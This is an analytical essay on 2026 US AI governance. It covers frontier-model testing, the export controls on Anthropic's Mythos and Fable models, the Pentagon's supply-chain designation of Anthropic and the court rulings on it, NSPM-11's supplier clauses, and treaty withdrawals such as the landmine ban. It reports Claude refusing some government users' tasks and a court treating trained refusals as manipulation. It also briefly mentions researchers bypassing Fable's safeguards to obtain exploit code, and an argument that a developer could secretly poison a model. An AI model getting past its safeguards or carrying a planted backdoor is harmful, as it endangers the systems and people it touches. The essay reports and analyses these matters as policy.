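The language changed more than the testing did. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the renamed American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. The clearest rollback was that voluntary arrangements replaced the duty in Biden's order to report safety tests to the government.

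### Mythos and the return of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations so they could fix their software. Officials who had dismissed AI safety rules now worried that hackers could get the same abilities.

In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the government might require new models to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

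The race argument still influenced the result. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, but Trump abandoned it because he feared it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model next. The 30-day early-access period runs until the release to those partners, and the order sets no date for a public release. It also states that nothing in its section on these models authorises mandatory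 licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of these tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order. But the new order focuses on cyberattacks, and its test for which models are covered does not include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model acting against its operators' wishes.

### The export controls of June 2026

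On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version, with stronger safeguards, of its new Mythos 5 model. Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to identify foreign users, so it switched off both models for everyone.

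Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. The company had a commercial reason to play down the risk, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

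Lutnick's legal argument was new. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, and companies had relied on that advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

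On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

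The controls also hurt allies. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If defenders in allied countries need such models to find flaws in their systems, restricting access can make those countries less secure.

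### A secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the start of August, then told a few companies at a meeting that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that did not attend do not know the terms they are being asked to accept.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents on the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The administration refused to release them despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials withheld all 30 records they found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

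Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details of a test of hacking ability could help an attacker. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could withhold those details and still publish its definition of a covered model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that no one has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

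The civilian testing centre has become less open too. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring more influence and money to the centre, whose $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that political staff could suppress its findings.

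### Control of developers and control of government

Before June 2026, a developer could ignore the government's testers. Developers now know that officials may withdraw a product within hours, so they may feel threatened into complying with a voluntary request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* come from opposite sides of American politics, but both describe the result as licensing in practice. This is stronger oversight of companies than Biden's order provided, at least for hacking.

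The Center for American Progress says the export controls contradicted Trump's promise not to require licences. There may be no legal contradiction, because the promise covered only one section of the order and Lutnick used a separate statute. But he reinterpreted export law to override the department's published reading, as government lawyers had done with surveillance law after 2001. This weakened a limit on the government's own power, so that part of the episode was a rollback.

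Few people outside the executive branch could check what Lutnick did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it four days later. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls lasted only 18 days, so a court would have had to rule very quickly to make a difference.

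The lack of checks makes abuse easier. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who control a company's access to its customers could demand concessions, including limits on what a model may say. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the government gives one political party a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. Neither cites evidence that such abuse has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out while the list of trusted partners is secret.

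Large developers may not object. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the leading companies help design the framework and can become trusted partners, while smaller rivals struggle to get in. A company that benefits from private access to officials has less reason to ask for public rules. Anthropic, however, called for a transparent statutory process through which the government could block unsafe models.

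### When fear adds oversight

Fear of China helped to justify looser rules in 2025 and export controls in 2026. In 2025 officials mainly saw AI as a weapon or source of power that America needed to get before China did, so they treated rules for developers as an obstacle. Mythos made them see an American product as a threat to American banks, hospitals and government networks. In the game's terms, the expected harm at home, c, had risen, which can give a government good reason to control its own developers even if its rival does nothing.

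The feared harm also determines what the new rules cover. A classified hacking test addresses the fears about Mythos but does nothing about biased decisions or surveillance. Officials probably respond faster to threats against banks and government systems than to harms to people with less influence.

Officials can see the same technology as both a danger and an advantage. Three days after his order on testing, Trump signed NSPM-11, ordering the government's security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to test their systems. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk in a separate dispute. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it wants powerful hacking tools and also decides which models are dangerous enough to need review.

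That dispute is another possible explanation for the export controls, though the administration's allies deny it. It doesn't easily explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so fear of hacking was probably one of the real reasons.

Fear of a technology can lead to oversight of the government as well. A year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the American nuclear programme under a civilian commission. The act also created a joint congressional committee and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", although much of the work stayed secret. Congress had leverage because the government had built the bomb itself and needed a law to move the programme out of army control. In 2026 private companies own the models and Lutnick could act under an existing statute, so the administration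 has needed Congress less.

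## Government pressure on AI companies' own limits

Private companies own the leading AI models, so they can refuse to supply them for certain purposes. A government that objects to such a limit can switch to another supplier or use powers that ordinary customers don't have. In 2026 the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits in both ways.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its commercial customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026 these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security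 problem. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be one the company feared.

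Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the government needs a product the first treats as too dangerous to use.

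Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

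The talks collapsed without an agreement. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models afterward to support operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the second statute to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

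| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
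| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's wider ban and most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's order. The government's entire justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote one working day after Hegseth announced the result. It warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a battle. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers dropped the point. They argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future version, although the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

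Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company. The statute allowed a designation only if milder measures would not work, and Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had considered any.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk was growing. Lin's order lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. Her permanent injunction was still in place in October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

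The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions",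 according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

These incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals that government lawyers kept citing in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix them. The dispute about the operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software contractor, questioned Claude's use. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But the 2018 Act is about the risk of future interference, and Katsas and Rao thought judges owed extra deference to the Pentagon's assessment of that risk.

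Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by openly enforcing a term that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes the same objection on behalf of suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Officials could label that company a risk too, because it could "deny" the government a service.

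The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict on why the government acted. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had never retaliated during the company's years of public advocacy. That reasonably explains ending the contract, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, which his own lawyers conceded no statute allowed. Lin reviewed that ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower designation, which partly explains why its judges saw an ordinary commercial dispute.

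On 13 October Anthropic asked all active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported.

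Courts rarely grant such requests, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive. The full court had announced no decision by early December, so the designation still stands.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut his budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own limits on military use, soldiers would also have to keep track of which rules applied to which software.

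The limits could also delay or block military operations. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. A model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse tasks it should perform. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

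These are good reasons to buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that officials could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures instead of a rarely used security law. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, which also gets it through other companies' products. An order covering those products would have dealt with that without banning unrelated business.

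The democratic argument also assumes that the law limits what officials can do with AI. In practice, "all lawful uses" means all uses that the government's lawyers approve, perhaps in secret, as they approved Stellar Wind. Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to assemble profiles of millions of Americans from data they can already obtain legally, so Anthropic was not overruling legislators when it refused to help with that.

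The case for the company starts from the ordinary freedom to decline work. A supplier that says openly what its product will not do lets the customer choose another. If the government punishes that openness, other suppliers learn to stay quiet or give in, including those whose engineers know of a real defect.

Losing the government's own business was the smaller part of the threat to Anthropic. Losing the Pentagon agreement would have cost the company at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on business with defence contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It had a reason to give a high figure, but even a quarter of that would be about five times the agreement's annual value.

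Some evidence suggests that the punishment frightened other suppliers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. But nobody can count the companies that quietly dropped a limit.

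Anthropic has coped with the designation. Amodei said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, since the designation under the 2018 Act covers only work for the Pentagon, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. A small firm that depends on defence contracts could not have taken the same risk.

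### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum replaced Joe Biden's rules on military and intelligence AI and made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(c) directs agencies to use contract terms to ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use" of an AI system the agencies rely on, or to switch it off, weaken it or substantially change it. Section 3(b) directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

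The first clause has an obvious justification, since no army wants software that a supplier can switch off remotely, even if the supplier objects to nothing. But the clause covers anything a company is able to do, regardless of its conduct or intentions, so a promise not to interfere would not satisfy it. The company would have to hand over a system it could no longer control, which Anthropic says it already does with the models it supplies to the Pentagon.

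It is less clear whether a written ban on some uses gives a company the "capability to prevent use". A contract does not physically stop anyone, although a supplier could sue over a breach. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the termination clause as covering AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, likewise treats it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Both descriptions are slightly broader than the clause itself, which requires repeated conduct. A company that asked for a limit once and then backed down should be safe from termination, and the clause may be meant to encourage that behaviour.

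Agencies can terminate a contract "for convenience", paying for the work done without assigning blame, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken its obligations and can damage its chances of winning other contracts. NSPM-11 allows either. Both are milder than a supply-chain designation because they do not extend to the company's work for other contractors. They also require no finding that the company is dangerous, so officials can use them more easily.

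### OpenAI and Google

Other companies loosened their limits without a public threat. In OpenAI's case, the prospect of government work seems to have been enough to prompt the change. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. It then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that the old ones had seemed to exclude work it supported, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

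On 27 February 2026, hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It agreed to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. It also said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, it added wording in early March against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

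The weapons limit in OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only where policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, so the limit may exclude very little. OpenAI answered that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, which would help if the Pentagon later relaxed them. It also planned to keep its own engineers and safety software involved. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic was losing. Outsiders have seen only excerpts of the contract.

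In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by saying that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google kept a general commitment to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it is much harder to hold the company to that than to a ban on weapons.

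Competition has also led companies to loosen their safety frameworks, the policies in which they promise precautions against dangerous models. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some of its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over two other limits, but on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped a promise in its framework not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such a promise made little sense for one company while competitors raced ahead.

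### What private limits can secure without law

Each company's limit covers only its own models. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but the Pentagon can ask another supplier's model to do whatever Claude's terms forbade. To stop a use altogether, every supplier with a good enough model would have to refuse, so a private limit becomes easier to avoid as the number of suppliers grows. In a hypothetical case where four suppliers each refuse with probability 0.8, independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If punishing one company cuts that probability to 0.5 for each, the chance falls to about 0.06. A government can therefore gain more from punishing one supplier than from using that supplier's product.

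Companies also struggle to enforce their limits. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and on classified systems it might never have learned of a violation. It could train a model to refuse forbidden tasks, which would work without monitoring use, but the D.C. Circuit has now accepted such training as grounds for a designation.

A refusal can still delay a demand and make it public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon publicized the department's insistence on "all lawful uses" and forced officials to defend it in two courts. Without the company's objection, the new clause might have passed as a detail of purchasing policy. Such publicity helps legislators, but it depends on the supplier having enough money to contest the demand.

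Congress could settle both parts of the dispute. A statute restricting autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Because elected representatives would have written the statute, it would also answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's position. Congress could also amend the 2018 Act to require evidence of deceit or hostile intent, which Henderson thinks the Act already requires, while leaving agencies free to end contracts in the ordinary way.

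To write such laws well, legislators need to know what agencies ask suppliers to do. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

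## Leaving treaties under military threat

Governments also make commitments to each other through treaties. Leaders who want to break a treaty must deal with foreign partners as well as opponents at home. Five countries that border Russia still left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

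### How withdrawal clauses work

Most treaties let a member leave if it gives notice, usually six or twelve months ahead, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012). But of 5,416 multilateral treaties registered between 1945 and 2004, more than 96 per cent never lost a member.

A departing state must obey the treaty until the notice period ends, which gives the other members time to prepare or to persuade it to stay. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but it announced its exit again in 2003.

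Arms treaties usually require a departing state to give its reasons, but they generally let it judge whether those reasons are good enough. Some also postpone a withdrawal if the state is at war, so that its army cannot drop rules about how to fight once the fighting starts.

| Treaty | Notice | Must give reasons | Exit delayed by war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | 12 months | No | Yes |
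| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Yes | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Yes | No |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | 6 months | Yes | Yes |

A notice period can encourage states to leave a treaty early. Under Article 20 of the landmine treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is then in an armed conflict, in which case it must wait until the conflict ends. A government that wants to be out of the treaty before an expected invasion therefore has to give notice at least six months before the invasion begins.

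### Five exits from the landmine ban

Lithuania's parliament voted 103 to 1 in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Defence Minister Laurynas Kasčiūnas argued that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, which Russia did not, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. In its *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025), the convention's presidency called the withdrawal unprecedented.

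Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence. In April, Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also planned to leave.

| Country | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
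|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 of 101 members in favour | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 413–15 | 20 February 2026 |

In Latvia, all the votes against leaving the Ottawa Convention came from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). LRT's *Lithuanian parliament votes overwhelmingly to leave landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that several Lithuanian critics of the plan were in the chamber but did not vote. In Poland, the governing coalition and the right-wing opposition both backed withdrawal, according to Notes from Poland (2025). In every country, at least 80 per cent of those voting supported withdrawal, so even the highest threshold in Bruce Ackerman's scheme for emergency powers would not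 have blocked it.

These votes came more than three years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and were not a panicked reaction like the one in Washington in October 2001. The danger to Russia's neighbours had not passed. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), the Estonian government called leaving a "limited and proportionate response". It argued that mines could help slow an invading army if combined with other weapons, and promised to keep obeying the general laws of war.

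It is harder to say whether these countries needed anti-personnel mines. Delval and Rogers (2025) point out in *Legality and Reality* that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. It also allows devices that a soldier sets off by hand. The five countries could therefore have mined their borders against tanks without leaving the treaty. But anti-vehicle mines are easier for enemy soldiers on foot to clear when no anti-personnel mines protect them, and Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia to defend.

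Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, said the Mine Ban Treaty exists to limit how states fight if war comes, and called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave when war might be near (Mines Action Canada, 2025). The exits were lawful, since Article 20 allows a state at peace to leave. But her objection still has force, because the five states joined between 2003 and 2012, when war with Russia seemed much less likely, and left when they thought they might have to fight.

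Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its border with Russia is far shorter than Finland's, and it had helped to create the treaty, which governments adopted in Oslo. Lebanon, which had cited security as an obstacle to joining since the early 2000s, joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, so Lebanese politicians may think of mines mainly as something to clear.

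Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty banning them, so it will not have a stockpile for years after leaving. Withdrawals from the treaty did not cause the rise in landmine casualties to at least 6,929 in 2025. The first withdrawal took effect only in the last week of that year, and half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

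The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was harder to undo than the equivalent American policy. The United States never joined the treaty, but in 2022 Joe Biden's administration restricted American use of the mines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy in a memo on 2 December 2025, with no vote and no notice period. Estonia's constitution, by contrast, requires parliament to approve leaving several kinds of treaty, including any that required changes to Estonian law (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

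The treaty's advantage over an ordinary statute was smaller. Estonia's law against transferring mines was still in force after the country left the treaty, probably because legislators had not got round to repealing it. A parliamentary committee had to propose a separate bill to do so, according to the Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*. Still, if a government writes a treaty's rules into domestic law, a later government that wants to abandon them must repeal that law as well as leave the treaty.

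### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so Article 20 would have kept it in the treaty until the fighting ended. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but his government chose to suspend the treaty instead. Parliament approved this on 15 July with no votes against, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. The notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

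The landmine treaty has no equivalent of the derogation clause that Britain used in 2001 to suspend some human rights obligations. Ukraine instead relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent depended on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

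In *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov defend the decision. Both are military lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity. They accept that war alone would hardly be enough to justify it, because governments wrote the treaty to apply in wartime. They cite two further changes from the Ukrainian bill: the failure of the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 when it agreed to give up Soviet nuclear weapons, and Russian leaders' alleged intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. They do not say whether these changes meet the legal test.

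Zavorotko and Plotnikov's practical argument is more persuasive. Ukrainians watched Russian minefields stop their army's offensive, so they don't believe campaigners who call mines ineffective. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which Ukraine could lawfully use. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukraine had cut its stockpile from 5.6 million anti-personnel mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while Russia and the armed groups it backed were laying them on Ukrainian land.

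Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The objectors have the better legal case because members promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and a right to suspend the treaty in wartime would make the delay in Article 20 pointless.

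But no court can enforce that view, and the members' meeting cannot punish anyone. Ukraine has since produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Article 20 kept Ukraine in the treaty but did not change what its army did. Membership may matter more after the war, because Ukraine will still have a legal duty to destroy its stocks and clear its land, and it says it intends to comply again.

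### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shoot down whatever the other fired back. George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

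Bush had the idea of leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty before the September 2001 attacks. In 1995 a study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recommended overturning the treaty, according to the foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*. Rusten (2010) writes in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* that on 1 May 2001 Bush announced plans for missile defences that would in all likelihood require withdrawal. Missile defences also could not have stopped hijacked airliners. The administration argued that the treaty prevented it from defending the country against "rogue states" such as North Korea, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

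The September 11 attacks made it easier for the United States to leave the ABM Treaty. On 7 September 2001, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict missile tests that would break the treaty, but they dropped the restriction after the attacks. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but kept working with the United States against terrorism, and the two countries signed a new nuclear arms treaty in May 2002, according to SLDinfo. Without the attacks, Bush would probably still have left the ABM Treaty, though perhaps later and after a harder fight in Congress.

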